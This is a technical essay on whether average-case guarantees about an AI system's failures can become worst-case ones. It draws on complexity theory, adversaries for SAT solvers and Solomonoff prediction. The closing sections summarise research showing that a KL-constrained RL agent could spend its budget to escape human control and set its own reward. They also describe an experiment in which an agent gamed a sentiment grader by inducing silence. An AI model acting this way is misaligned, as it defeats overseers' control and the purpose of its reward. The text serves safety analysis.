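The argument works for misbehaviour as well as for slowness. Suppose that F is decidable, meaning that some program takes any input, always halts and correctly reports whether the input is in F. Let K(F) be the length of the shortest such program. If F contains any input of length n, one can find the first by going through all strings of length n in order and testing each. The description consists of the test, the number n and a fixed search loop, so

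K(first failure of length n) ≤ K(F) + K(n) + O(1).

The weight of F is at least the weight of this one member:

m(F) ≥ 2^(−(K(F) + K(n) + O(1))).

An average guarantee m(F) ≤ ε with ε smaller than this therefore proves that no failure of length n exists. A search that goes through all lengths in turn does not need to be given n, so if ε is below 2^(−(K(F) + O(1))), F is empty and the average guarantee is a worst-case guarantee.

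In *Avoiding Simplicity is Complex*, Allender and Spakowski (2010) call it "a trivial observation" that if a decidable set contains any strings of length n, one of them has complexity log n + O(1). They treat the set as fixed while n grows, so K(F) is part of the O(1) constant. But for a safety guarantee about one particular system, K(F) is usually by far the largest term.

Above the threshold, m(F) still indicates roughly how simple the simplest failure is. In principle, a set with enough members could have a large total weight even if every member were complex. Epstein and Levin (2011), in *Sets Have Simple Members*, proved that this can hardly happen for finite sets that anyone could produce. In bits, the total weight of such a set differs from the weight of its simplest member by at most a logarithmic term plus the information that the set holds about the halting problem, the question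 of which programs eventually stop. They argue that no process can generate a set with much of this information. For practical purposes, then, m(F) ≤ 2^(−100) is roughly equivalent to every failure having a complexity of at least about 100 bits.

The exceptional sets exist mathematically. One example is the set of all n-bit strings whose complexity is at least n. None of these strings is simple, and together they make up a constant share of m's weight at that length. A system that failed on exactly these inputs would defeat the argument, but no program can decide which strings they are.

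The theorem also constrains systems whose failures are all complex. *Occam Bound on Lowest Complexity of Elements* (Levin, 2014), a later version of the paper, states it in terms of information. If every member of a set has a complexity of at least k bits, the set itself contains about k bits of information about each member, apart from any information about the halting problem. A few long strings chosen at random form such a set, but a description of the set contains the strings. Similarly, if a system has only complex failures, the system and its test together contain most of the information needed to specify each failure. An attacker who has both may still be unable to extract that information.

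### The price of reaching the threshold

For a network with a billion 16-bit weights, a program that decides F may have to contain all the weights, the code that runs the network and the test for misbehaviour. K(F) can then be about 16 billion bits, and ε would have to be below 2^(−16,000,000,000). K(F) may be smaller, because the weights may compress well. The training program, together with its data and random seed, also describes the weights, but for many models the data is larger than the weights. Nobody can confirm the length of the shortest description.

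The requirement becomes much milder if the guarantee uses m(x|S), the universal distribution for programs that may read the system, which gives x a weight of about 2^(−K(x|S)). Describing the system's parameters then takes no bits, and the threshold depends only on the length of the program that tests for failure.

| What programs may read | What the description of the first failure must add | Approximate upper limit on ε |
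|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The network's 16 billion bits and a short test | 2^(−16 billion) |
| The network | A test of one kilobyte | 2^(−8,000) |
| The network | A test that uses a second network of the same size as a judge | 2^(−16 billion) |
| The network and the judge | One kilobyte of code that connects them | 2^(−8,000) |

A kilobyte may be enough to check whether a small change to a photograph changes its label, but it is probably too little to recognise harmful medical advice or a subtle software flaw. Developers therefore often use another model to judge such outputs. If that model sometimes errs, this also changes what the guarantee covers, because F then contains the inputs that the model flags, which are not necessarily those that do harm.

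Testing falls far short of even the milder threshold. A billion tests without a failure certify about 28 bits, and the mildest case in the table needs 8,000. Below the threshold, "m(F) is at most ε" and "F is empty" are equivalent, so a mathematical proof of the bound would have to show that the system never fails, and the average guarantee offers no easier way to show this.

Another drawback of m(x|S) is that it depends on the system, so it changes whenever the developer retrains the model, and a bound for the old version does not carry over. It also gives a large weight to any input that a short program can compute from the network, including inputs that ordinary users would never type. This is appropriate for an adversary who has stolen the weights, but it describes everyday use poorly.

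### What the argument assumes

The argument applies only if a computer can test for failure. A network with finite precision and limited input and output lengths always finishes its computation, so F is decidable once someone has written the test. A test that confirms every failure but sometimes runs forever on harmless inputs is also enough, because the search can run many tests in parallel and stop at the first confirmation. The argument does not apply if the definition of misbehaviour exists only in people's judgement, or if it concerns an agent's behaviour over an unlimited future and no finite observation can confirm a failure.

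It also needs m, a distribution that nobody can sample reliably. Miltersen (1990), in *The Complexity of Malign Ensembles*, gave the name "malign" to distributions that, like m, make average running time equal worst-case running time for a whole class of algorithms. He proved that for the class of all algorithms that take more than linear time, no malign distribution has probabilities that can be calculated in polynomial time. So a developer cannot replace m with a tractable distribution that does everything m does, although a tractable one might still expose the failures of a narrower class of systems.

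Li and Vitanyi's theorem has a similar consequence for NP-complete problems, whose solutions are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. Under m, every algorithm for such a problem takes more than polynomial time on average, unless P = NP, which would mean that fast algorithms exist for all of them even in the worst case. The survey *Average-Case Complexity* explains that a useful theory of average difficulty therefore has to restrict the distributions it considers, most naturally to those that an efficient program can sample. With that restriction, average difficulty no longer automatically coincides with worst-case difficulty.

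The most serious omission is running time. The search in the proof may have to test every possible input, and there are 2^(1,200,000) possible 1.2-million-bit images. Suppose a system fails only on 10,000-bit inputs whose 256-bit cryptographic fingerprint matches a value stored in its code. Given the system, the first such input has a complexity of perhaps a few hundred bits, because a short loop trying all inputs in order would eventually print it. But with a sound fingerprint function, the loop would need around 10^77 attempts. Epstein and Levin state that their analysis ignores the problem of finding short programs efficiently. Allender and Spakowski show that once running time counts towards complexity, the "trivial observation" turns into long-standing open problems.

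## What changes when the adversary has limited computing time?

Li and Vitanyi's theorem relies on a search through every possible input, which no real adversary can carry out. In a more realistic theory, only fast programs count when measuring how simple an input is, and adversaries must be able to produce their inputs efficiently. In complexity theory, "efficiently" means in polynomial time, so the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Most results in this area concern programs that solve logical puzzles, where a failure has an exact definition.

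### Problems that are easy on average

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check efficiently. An example is whether a road network has a route that visits every town exactly once. This problem is NP-complete, so a method that always solved it efficiently would give an efficient method for every problem in NP, and nobody knows such a method. But the problem is easy to solve for most networks. Hirahara (2021) notes in *Average-Case Hardness of NP from Exponential Worst-Case Hardness Assumptions* that if a coin flip decides whether a road connects each pair of towns, known algorithms find the answer in expected linear time.

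Levin founded the theory of such cases in 1986. It studies distributional problems, each of which pairs a question with a distribution over its inputs. The theory usually requires the distribution to be samplable, meaning that an efficient randomized program can draw from it. Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma (2007), in *If NP Languages Are Hard on the Worst-Case*, treat samplable distributions as a model of "real-life" inputs, since whatever produces the inputs has to finish in a reasonable time. Cryptography also depends on samplable distributions. It isn't enough for RSA that a few hard-to-factor numbers exist, because a user must be able to quickly draw numbers that an eavesdropper will usually fail to factor.

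A plain average of running times turns out to be a fragile measure. Suppose a program takes 2^n steps on one of the 2^n inputs of length n, and n steps on each of the others. If all inputs are equally likely, the average is about n + 1. On a slower type of computer that squares every running time, the one bad input takes 2^(2n) steps and adds 2^n to the average, so the same program now counts as exponentially slow. Levin's definition avoids this by taking a root first. A program with running time t(x) is polynomial on average under a distribution σ if, for some number k, the sum over all inputs of

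σ(x) · t(x)^(1/k) / |x|

is finite, where |x| is the length of x. The program may take a very long time on some inputs, provided that these are correspondingly rare.

### Five possible worlds

In 1995, Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, exactly one of which is ours. All five are consistent with what anyone has proved about NP. They differ in whether NP is hard in the worst case, whether it is hard on average under some samplable distribution, and whether cryptography is possible. Cryptography needs at least a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs.

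The last column of the table applies these worlds to an attacker who has a system's code and an efficient test for failure.

| World | NP in the worst case | NP on average | Cryptography | Can the attacker find a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | Easy | Easy | None | Yes, whenever one exists |
| Heuristica | Hard | Easy | None | Usually, for systems that come from a known efficient process |
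| Pessiland | Hard | Hard | None | Not always, but nobody can plant a hidden failure and keep the key |
| Minicrypt | Hard | Hard | One-way functions, but no public keys | Not if someone has hidden it behind a one-way function |
| Cryptomania | Hard | Hard | Public-key encryption | As in Minicrypt |

The entry for Pessiland follows from an observation in *An improving on Gutfreund, Shaltiel, and Ta-Shma's paper* (Vereshchagin, 2011). If a program can generate hard puzzles together with their solutions, then the function that takes each puzzle-and-solution pair and returns only the puzzle is one-way. Someone who plants a failure and remembers the input that triggers it has generated such a pair. In Pessiland, programs can easily generate hard puzzles, but only without their solutions.

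### A universal distribution with a time limit

The time-bounded complexity of x, written K^t(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t(|x|) steps, for a fixed polynomial t. The time-bounded universal distribution, m^t, gives x a weight of 2^(−K^t(x)).

Unlike m, it is easy to sample approximately. Antunes and Fortnow describe the procedure:

1. Pick a length n, with a probability of about 1/n².
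2. Pick a program length between 1 and n, each with equal probability.
3. Write a program of that length by flipping coins.
4. Run it for t(n) steps, and output the result if it has n bits.

With a time limit, the tester no longer needs to know whether a program will ever stop. Each string x of length n comes up with probability at least about 2^(−K^t(x))/n³. For inputs of 1,000 bits, dividing by n³ has the same effect as adding about 30 bits to K^t(x). A tester who cares about only one length can skip the first step, which reduces the addition to about 10 bits.

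When programs are this short, testing all of them is better than sampling. There are about a billion programs of at most 29 bits, and a tester could run each one up to the time limit and give its output to the system as input. If the system handles every input correctly, then no input with a time-bounded complexity of 29 bits or less makes it fail. This is a worst-case guarantee for that class of inputs, although 29 bits is less than four characters of plain text.

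To cover longer attack programs, we would want m^t to dominate every samplable distribution, just as m dominates every distribution that a program can approximate from below. This is harder to prove. Suppose an attack program flips 1,000 coins, and 2^900 of the 2^1,000 outcomes lead it to print x. Then x has probability 2^(−100), and m^t would have to give it a similar weight. But writing down any one of those outcomes takes 1,000 bits, and there may be no obvious program of about 100 bits that prints x quickly.

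A list of slightly more than 2^100 randomly chosen outcomes would very probably include one that leads to x. One could then describe x by its position in the list, which takes little more than 100 bits. The list is far too long to store, so Antunes and Fortnow replace it with the output of a pseudo-random generator that quickly computes any entry from its position.

Their generator exists under an unproved assumption: that some problem solvable in 2^(O(n)) steps has no circuits of size 2^(o(n)), even if the circuits may contain gates that solve problems from the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, one level above NP. Roughly, the assumption is that some long computations have no drastic shortcut, even with a powerful helper. It implies that for every samplable distribution σ there are polynomials t and q such that

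σ(x) ≤ q(|x|) · m^t(x).

A tester can sample from a distribution that dominates m^t, but probably cannot compute its probabilities efficiently. If any such distribution had efficiently computable probabilities, secure pseudo-random generators could not exist.

### Computational depth

The computational depth of x is K^t(x) − K(x), the number of bits by which the time limit lengthens the shortest description of x. An input is deep if it has a short description but every program that short takes too long to print it.

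Efficient adversaries rarely produce deep inputs. If x has depth at least d, its weight under m^t is at most 2^(−d) times 2^(−K(x)). The weights 2^(−K(x)) sum to at most one, so the total weight under m^t of all inputs with depth at least d is at most 2^(−d). By the domination inequality, an efficient adversary produces such an input of length n with probability at most q(n)·2^(−d). For example, if q(n) is n³, an adversary who submits 1,000-bit inputs produces one with depth at least 100 bits with probability at most about 2^(−70).

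An adversary can get around this bound by searching for years in advance and storing the failing input in a program that prints it instantly. This doesn't contradict the theory, because n grows without limit there and a fixed program can store failures for only finitely many lengths. For a single real system, the stored input adds to the length of the attack program, which raises the constant hidden in q. An attacker with 1,000 bits of storage can therefore submit any 1,000-bit input, however deep it is.

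### The theorem of Antunes and Fortnow

Under the same hardness assumption, Antunes and Fortnow proved that the following two statements are equivalent for any yes-or-no problem L:

- L is solvable in polynomial time on average under every samplable distribution.
- For every polynomial p, some algorithm solves L on each input x in at most 2^(O(K^p(x) − K(x) + log|x|)) steps.

The first statement is about averages, while the second limits the running time on each input separately. The algorithm takes polynomial time on every input with a depth of order log|x| or less, and it can be exponentially slow only on inputs of great depth.

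The core of the argument assumes the second statement, which can be written as a running time of (|x|·2^(K^p(x) − K(x)))^c for some constant c. Taking the c-th root and dividing by |x|, as in Levin's definition, leaves 2^(K^p(x) − K(x)). Multiplying this by the weight of x under m^p, which is 2^(−K^p(x)), gives 2^(−K(x)). These terms sum to at most one, so the algorithm is polynomial on average under m^p. Since the time-bounded distributions dominate the samplable ones up to a polynomial factor, the algorithm is also polynomial on average under the samplable distributions.

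For the other direction, suppose that the sum in Levin's definition is finite under m^p. After rescaling, its terms form a distribution that a program can approximate, so the unbounded distribution m dominates it. Each term is therefore at most a constant times 2^(−K(x)), and solving for the running time gives the second statement.

We can treat slowness as failure by stopping the algorithm after a fixed time and counting every unanswered input as a failure. If c is 2, the inputs have 1,000 bits and the developer allows |x|^10 steps, or about 2^100, then the algorithm fails only on inputs with a depth of more than about 40 bits. In practice nobody knows c, and the exact depth of an input is not computable, so the theorem describes what the failures have in common but doesn't provide a test for them.

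### Which inputs escape

Three 1,000-bit inputs show how depth differs from complexity. Suppose that the third is the only 1,000-bit failure, that a 300-bit program finds it by testing all 1,000-bit strings in order, and that there is no faster way to find it.

| Input | Shortest program | Shortest fast program | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | About 30 bits | About 30 bits | About 0 |
| Coin flips | About 1,000 bits | About 1,000 bits | About 0 |
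| First failure found by exhaustive search | About 300 bits | About 1,000 bits | About 700 bits |

A string of coin flips looks complicated, but a program that contains the string can print it immediately, so it is as shallow as a string of zeros. If a problem is easy on average under every samplable distribution, an algorithm solves it quickly on every shallow string. Slow inputs must be rare, so each can be described by its position in a list of slow inputs, which is a shorter description than typical coin flips have. But recovering the string from that position requires working through an enormous list.

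The third input escapes the guarantee. Without a time limit, it has substantial weight, about 2^(−300), which is why the theorem about m worked. With the limit, its weight falls to about 2^(−1,000). An adversary with limited time would also struggle to find it, because the search may take 2^1,000 tests.

Failures are this deep only if they are extremely rare and follow no pattern that helps a search. If one string in 2^40 makes the system fail and the failures are scattered at random, an adversary who counts up from zero will reach the first one after about 2^40 steps, or about 18 minutes at a billion tests per second. That failure consists of some 960 zeros followed by about 40 other bits, so a short program can store those bits and print it at once. Its depth is at most slightly more than 40 bits. McIlroy's slow lists for quicksort are even more clearly shallow for anyone who has the sorting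 routine, because his program constructs them directly.

### Asking a solver about its own mistakes

Depth makes it possible for a system to have failures that no efficient adversary can find. But Gutfreund and colleagues showed that an efficient adversary can find failures in one important kind of system, efficient SAT solvers. SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. Given the code of any efficient SAT solver that makes mistakes, their procedure efficiently produces at most three formulas, at least one of which the solver gets wrong.

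The procedure first turns the solver, which only returns yes or no, into a searcher that must find a solution before it returns yes. Suppose the solver returns yes on the formula "(a or b) and not b". The searcher runs the solver on the two formulas it gets by setting a to true, which leaves "not b", and to false, which leaves "b and not b". If the solver returns yes on either, the searcher keeps that value of a and goes on to the next variable. If the solver returns no on both, its answers are inconsistent, because a formula is satisfiable exactly when at least one of the two formulas made by setting a variable is. The searcher then stops and reports all three formulas. If it gets through all the variables, it checks the resulting assignment and returns yes only if the assignment satisfies the original formula, so a yes from the searcher is always correct.

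Now consider the statement "there is a satisfiable formula of length n to which the searcher does not answer yes". This statement belongs to NP, because anyone can prove it by presenting such a formula with a satisfying assignment and running the searcher on it. Since SAT is NP-complete, a standard translation turns the statement into a formula, φ, that is satisfiable exactly when the statement is true. Suppose that it is true for some n. The procedure gives φ to the searcher, and one of three things happens:

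1. The searcher reports a contradiction. It then has at most three formulas, and the solver is wrong about at least one.
2. The solver says no to φ. Since φ is satisfiable, φ itself is a formula that the solver gets wrong.
3. The searcher finds a satisfying assignment for φ. This assignment spells out a satisfiable formula x on which the searcher fails. The procedure runs the searcher on x, and because it cannot answer yes, either it reports a contradiction or the solver says no to x, which is a mistake.

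So the solver either is wrong about whether it makes mistakes or helps to find one. The searcher is necessary because a solver's mistakes may all be false "yes" answers. Proving that a "yes" is false requires showing that a formula has no solution, and nobody knows a short way to do this in general.

The proof relies on the solver being efficient, because φ has to describe a complete run of it. If the solver takes n^a steps, the procedure may take n^(d·a²) steps, where d is a constant. The exponent contains a² because the solver has to process a formula that describes one of its own runs. The adversary therefore needs considerably more time than the solver, though still polynomial time. The adversary does not always have to read the solver's code. Gutfreund and colleagues report that Albert Atserias later found hard formulas for small circuits using only queries to the circuits.

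The procedure doesn't identify which of the three formulas the solver gets wrong. Adam Smith therefore asked for a "dream-breaker", which outputs a satisfiable formula on which the solver fails, together with a solution that proves the failure. If one-way functions exist, one can build a dream-breaker by having the solver try to invert such a function on a random input. Vereshchagin reports that later work needed only the weaker assumption that NP is hard in the worst case for randomized algorithms.

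### Why there is no Super-Heuristica

An adversary can use the procedure to generate inputs by picking at random from the candidate formulas for a given length. There are at most six candidates, since some may come from a run of the procedure at a shorter length. This gives a samplable distribution on which a deterministic solver errs at least one time in six, for infinitely many lengths. For randomized solvers, the original paper guarantees an error rate of 3%. Vereshchagin raised this to almost one in three, if the adversary may vary the length of the formulas.

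Gutfreund and colleagues use the result to rule out a sixth world, which they call Super-Heuristica. In this world, NP would still be hard in the worst case, but a single algorithm would do well on every samplable distribution, whereas in Heuristica each distribution may need its own. But if a SAT solver is right at least five times in six on every samplable distribution, the searcher built from it is correct on every formula, with exceptions at only finitely many lengths, so NP is easy in the worst case.

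Christiano proposes requiring good behaviour on every distribution that is easy to sample from. If "easy" means in polynomial time, this requirement is about as hard for SAT solvers to meet as a worst-case guarantee.

The argument applies only when the system can process questions about its own computation and the problem's instances split into smaller instances of the same kind. For example, nobody can give an image classifier the question "do you misclassify any image?" and check its answer this way. The theorem also doesn't cover an adversary with less computing time than the system, because the procedure has to run the solver.

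### Who moves first

The theorem lets the adversary see the solver before choosing a distribution, so the adversary can choose a different distribution for each solver. This is a weaker result than showing that a single distribution defeats all solvers.

| Who moves first | Statement | Does it follow if NP is hard in the worst case? |
|---|---|---|
| The solver | For every efficient solver, there is a samplable distribution on which it often errs | Yes |
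| The adversary | There is one samplable distribution on which every efficient solver often errs | Unknown |
| The adversary, with slightly more than polynomial time | There is one distribution on which every efficient solver errs, at a rate that may slowly fall towards zero | Yes |

Cryptography needs the second statement because the person who generates a key cannot know which program an eavesdropper will use, and the eavesdropper may have far more computing time. In the first statement, whoever generates the inputs has the advantage because they can simulate the solver. Gutfreund and colleagues consider this difference fundamental and doubt that their technique can overcome it.

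They obtained the third statement by mixing adversaries. To generate an input of length n, the mixed adversary picks a program at random from the beginning of a list of all programs, runs it for slightly more than polynomial time and submits its output. It draws from more of the list as n grows, so the program that defeats a given solver is eventually included. The construction resembles the mixture that defines m and has the same weakness. If the program that defeats the solver is 1,000 bits long, it may be around position 2^1,000 in the list, and the guaranteed error rate is then below 10^(−300).

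For a developer, the first statement means that passing one fixed test, however hard, does not protect a solver from an adversary who later studies that solver. The second would mean that one generator of test inputs could expose failures in every efficient solver, including those nobody has written yet.

### The status of Heuristica and Pessiland

Excluding Heuristica means proving that if NP is hard in the worst case, it is also hard on average under some fixed samplable distribution. Random self-reduction establishes such a link for some problems, but nobody has established one for an NP-complete problem. Andrej Bogdanov and Luca Trevisan showed that a large class of proofs cannot work unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists consider unlikely. These are the proofs that treat the average-case algorithm as a black box and choose all their queries to it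 in advance.

Hirahara (2018), in *Non-black-box Worst-case to Average-case Reductions within NP*, avoided this barrier by using the algorithm's efficiency, as Gutfreund and colleagues had done. He studied time-bounded complexity itself, and proved that if it is easy on average to decide whether a string has a short, fast program, then a randomized algorithm can efficiently find a nearly shortest one for every string. If the shortest fast program for a string has k bits, the algorithm finds one that is roughly √k bits longer and somewhat slower. A proof that this approximation is NP-hard would rule out Heuristica.

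In 2021, Hirahara excluded a variant of Heuristica under an assumption stronger than P ≠ NP, that some problem in NP takes more than 2^(O(n/log n)) steps in the worst case. Under this assumption, some distributional problem in NP has no algorithm that is fast on average and whose running time can be efficiently bounded in advance. Hirahara described the original question, which assumes only P ≠ NP, as still open.

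Assumptions of this kind have looked less safe since OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis in October 2026. Under that hypothesis, even formulas built from clauses of three variables take exponential time to solve. OpenAI's algorithm handles formulas with n variables and clauses of any fixed size in about 2^(n·log log n/√(log n)) steps. But Fortnow explains in a post on the blog Computational Complexity, *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), that the algorithm yields nothing new for other NP problems such as the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into such formulas adds too many variables. Hirahara's assumption covers all of NP, so the refutation does not contradict it.

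Excluding Pessiland means showing that if NP is hard on average, one-way functions exist. Hirahara and Nanashima (2026), in *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, call this a long-standing open question and reduce it to a narrow gap. They study the task of estimating the length of the shortest program that correctly labels most examples from an unknown source. Their parameter ℓ measures how far the source is from the universal distribution and is, up to a constant factor, the logarithm of the density ratio between them. NP is hard on average exactly when estimating the program's length within a factor of ℓ^(1−o(1)) is hard on average. One-way functions exist exactly when the task is still hard on average if the allowed factor is a constant multiple of ℓ. We therefore live in Pessiland only if the task is hard for the first factor and easy for the second. Hirahara and Nanashima take this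 as a sign that Pessiland is very unlikely, but say that closing the gap will require new ideas.

Both questions depend on P versus NP, which was still open in December 2026. OpenAI released solutions to 372 open mathematical problems that October, but Fortnow judged in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that none of them brought an answer closer. He wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that even if P ≠ NP, SAT solvers and neural networks could work well on the problems people care about. Each of those SAT solvers would still have an efficient adversary, by the theorem of Gutfreund and colleagues.

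## What do Solomonoff-style guarantees promise against an optimizer?

Gutfreund and colleagues' adversary gives a solver separate questions, but a predictor learns from a sequence as it goes along. An adversary who controls the sequence therefore also controls what the predictor learns. Solomonoff's method has two guarantees for this situation, and both follow from one inequality. In each, the permitted error grows with the complexity of what the predictor has to match.

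### Two bounds on prediction errors

Each of Solomonoff's hypotheses is a program that assigns probabilities to the next symbol, given the symbols so far. A hypothesis ν starts with a weight of 2^(−K(ν)), and the predictor ξ is the weighted mixture of all hypotheses. Like m, this mixture dominates each of its components, so every string x satisfies

ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x).

Taking logarithms gives

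log₂(1/ξ(x)) ≤ log₂(1/ν(x)) + K(ν).

The left side is the predictor's total log loss on x. A step adds one bit if the predictor gave the correct symbol a probability of one half, and about ten bits if it gave it one in a thousand. Learning theorists call the predictor's excess loss over a competitor "regret". The inequality limits regret to K(ν) bits on every sequence, including any that an adversary chooses. The guarantee holds for worst-case data, but it is weighted by the competitor's simplicity, so the predictor may do much worse than a complex competitor.

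Solomonoff's own bound is an average over data. Suppose that a random source μ, which is one of the hypotheses, produces a sequence of bits. If we set ν = μ and average the inequality over sequences drawn from μ, the expected regret is the KL divergence of μ from ξ, which is therefore at most K(μ) bits. This divergence is the sum of the expected divergences at each step. If p is the true probability that the next bit is 1 and q is the predicted one, the divergence at that step is at least 2(p − q)² nats. The total expected squared error over an infinite sequence is therefore

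Σ E[(p − q)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ) ≈ 0.35 K(μ).

For a source with a complexity of 1,000 bits, the total expected squared error is at most about 350. The expected number of predictions that are off by 0.1 or more is then at most 35,000, however long the sequence.

It follows that the predictions converge to the truth with probability one, but they can still fail to converge on exceptional sequences. In 2004, Hutter and Andrej Muchnik showed that, for some versions of the universal mixture, these exceptions include sequences that pass every computable test of randomness for μ, so no such test could expose them as atypical of μ.

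The regret bound is more useful against an adversary. If the adversary is a 1,000-bit program that prints a fixed sequence, the competitor that runs the same program has no loss, so Solomonoff's predictor loses at most 1,000 bits in total. It loses more than one bit whenever it gives the correct symbol a probability below one half, so it does this fewer than 1,000 times. But since the bound limits only the total, the predictor could lose nearly all 1,000 bits on a single prediction. And if no simple program predicts the adversary's data well, low regret guarantees little. On a sequence of coin flips, both the predictor and its best competitor are wrong about half the time.

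### Reversing a predictor's guesses

Solomonoff's predictor is not computable, so nobody can run it. Any deterministic predictor that can be run will guess every bit wrong on some sequence. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, constructs this sequence by making each bit the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing the earlier bits. For example, if a predictor first guesses 0 and then always guesses that the last bit will repeat, the sequence is 10101010…, an easy pattern to continue.

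A program for this sequence consists of the predictor p and a short loop that reverses its answers. If ω is the sequence and c is the length of the loop,

K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c.

Suppose that p can learn every computable sequence of complexity at most n bits, meaning that it makes only finitely many mistakes on each. Since p never stops making mistakes on ω, K(ω) must be greater than n, and so K(p) must be greater than n − c. A predictor that learns all sequences of up to a million bits of complexity must therefore have a complexity of at least about a million bits itself, however much data and computing time it has.

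Legg also shows that slightly more than n bits are enough. The predictor stores one number, h, which counts the programs of at most n bits that print forever. At each step, it runs all programs of up to that length in parallel until h of them have printed enough symbols, then predicts the next symbol from one whose output matches the data so far. Eventually, only the h programs that print forever will have printed enough symbols. Writing down h takes roughly n bits, and no general method can calculate it.

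Simple predictors can learn some very complex sequences. A predictor that always guesses 0 will learn any sequence that eventually becomes all zeros, even if it begins with a billion random bits. But the same predictor is wrong at every step of 1111…, so success on complex data does not imply success on simple data.

"Simple" here means no more complex than the predictor. If the predictor is a large network, ω's complexity may be billions of bits, although someone who has the network can describe ω in a few hundred. The adversary can produce this failure without a search by running the predictor once per symbol, so the failure isn't computationally deep for anyone with a copy. Randomising the guesses helps only partly. The adversary can estimate the predictor's probabilities and choose the less likely symbol, which keeps the predictor's success rate at about one half or below.

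The adversary does need to be able to do everything the predictor does. Leshem (2026), in *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor*, shows how well a predictor can do against weaker opponents. A primitive-recursive program fixes the length of each loop before starting it, so it always halts, and another program can list all programs of this kind. Leshem's predictor combines the forecasters on this list, adding them one at a time and weighting each by its past performance. On every sequence, its average loss per step exceeds any given forecaster's by at most an amount that shrinks to zero. An adversary who generates a sequence with a primitive-recursive program therefore cannot keep the predictor's error rate above zero. But the predictor itself is not primitive-recursive, and Leshem proves that no computable predictor can match all computable competitors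 in this way.

### An imitator as a restraint on an optimizer

Developers also use predictors to restrain other systems. When they train a language model by reinforcement learning, they commonly penalise its KL divergence from a base model trained only to imitate text. The bound on KL budgets given earlier then limits how often the trained model does things the base model rarely does. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines how much protection this gives if the base model is an ideal Bayesian imitator of people the developers trust.

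A policy is a rule that gives each action a probability, depending on what has happened so far. Suppose the trusted people never take a certain action and the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. The divergence of the people's policy from the imitator's is 0.01 nats, so the imitation is excellent by the usual training measure. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has a divergence of zero from the imitator. But its divergence from the people is infinite, because it sometimes takes an action they never take, so a policy can be close to a good imitation without being close to the original.

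Their main theorem concerns situations that the imitator has never seen. Let U be the agent's utility function, and let E be an event that now happens for the first time. Let v be any value below the best that the agent can expect. The theorem states that some policy achieves more than v while its divergence from the imitator, over the agent's whole remaining lifetime, is at most about

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ(history)) + d bits.

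The constant d covers the code for a search, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. The third term is the length of a number that the search needs as input. Choosing v so that this number is short may mean settling for slightly less utility.

The proof pairs every hypothesis ν about how the trusted people act with a twin, ν′, which agrees with ν until E happens and predicts that they will maximise the agent's utility, U, from then on. The twin's program is at most Δ bits longer, so its initial weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of ν. Until E first happens, the two make the same predictions, so data can't change the ratio of their weights. When E happens, the imitator therefore assigns a total weight of about 2^(−Δ) to the people starting to maximise U. The agent can act like them for a penalty of at most about Δ bits.

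The domination argument also applies here, but now it favours the optimizer. A mixture is a good source of test inputs because it covers every simple adversary, but it is a poor restraint because it also gives weight to every simple way of misbehaving. Replacing the KL budget with a limit on the density ratio doesn't remove the problem, because a quantilizer that uses the imitator as its reference can select the same behaviour once 1/q is well above 2^Δ.

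The agent uses Δ bits only once, when it switches to maximising U. If a developer allows a thousandth of a bit per step, an agent that runs for a million steps has a total budget of 1,000 bits. If Δ is 500 bits, the agent could wait for a suitable event, use half its budget on the switch and then maximise U indefinitely.

Whether this is dangerous depends on U. A program that adds up rewards is very short, so K(U) is small for a reinforcement learning agent. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent clever enough to see that it can permanently obtain the maximum reward only by escaping human control and setting its own reward. Such an agent could do this without exceeding its budget, even if no person in the training data ever would. If near-maximal reward were harmless, the theorem would give no reason to worry.

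More training data helps very little. As the data make some events familiar, the simplest event yet to occur becomes more complex, and Δ rises. But Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity, even log log log t. For example, time step 10^100 takes very few bits to describe, as do some far later steps, so there is always a simple event still to come. That event may lie far beyond the agent's lifetime, so the result alone doesn't show that an opportunity will arrive soon. For that, they point to self-driving cars, which keep meeting road conditions that are absent from enormous datasets.

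Cohen and colleagues also consider limiting total variation distance, which measures how much probability two policies assign differently, and find it worse than limiting KL divergence. An agent with a limit on total variation distance raises only the probabilities of actions that are optimal for its utility function, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of the trusted one. A KL limit at least prevents the agent from taking actions that have zero probability under the base policy.

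### An experiment with Mixtral

Cohen and colleagues tested for this weakness in a real imitator, Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. Mixtral wrote a student's lines in a conversation, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's. After each student reply, a second model, DistilBERT, rated the reply's sentiment between 0 and 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. Each conversation stopped at 256 tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

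Mixtral was also the base policy. The researchers capped each agent's total divergence from Mixtral in a conversation at either 10 or 20 nats. They trained four agents with the 10-nat cap and three with the 20-nat cap, then discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it learned to get much less reward than the others.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent playing the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. DistilBERT rated an empty reply as neutral, which earned a reward of 0.5, and empty replies left room for many more. The agent used much of its budget on the first few empty replies. After that, Mixtral predicted that the silence would continue, so maintaining it used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent could not make silence certain, but it used nearly all of its budget to make silence more likely.

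The researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo to compare pairs of transcripts. It preferred the teachers that had moved less far from the base model.

| Comparison | Rated "better" | Rated "more complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| Base model or 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model or 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent or 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

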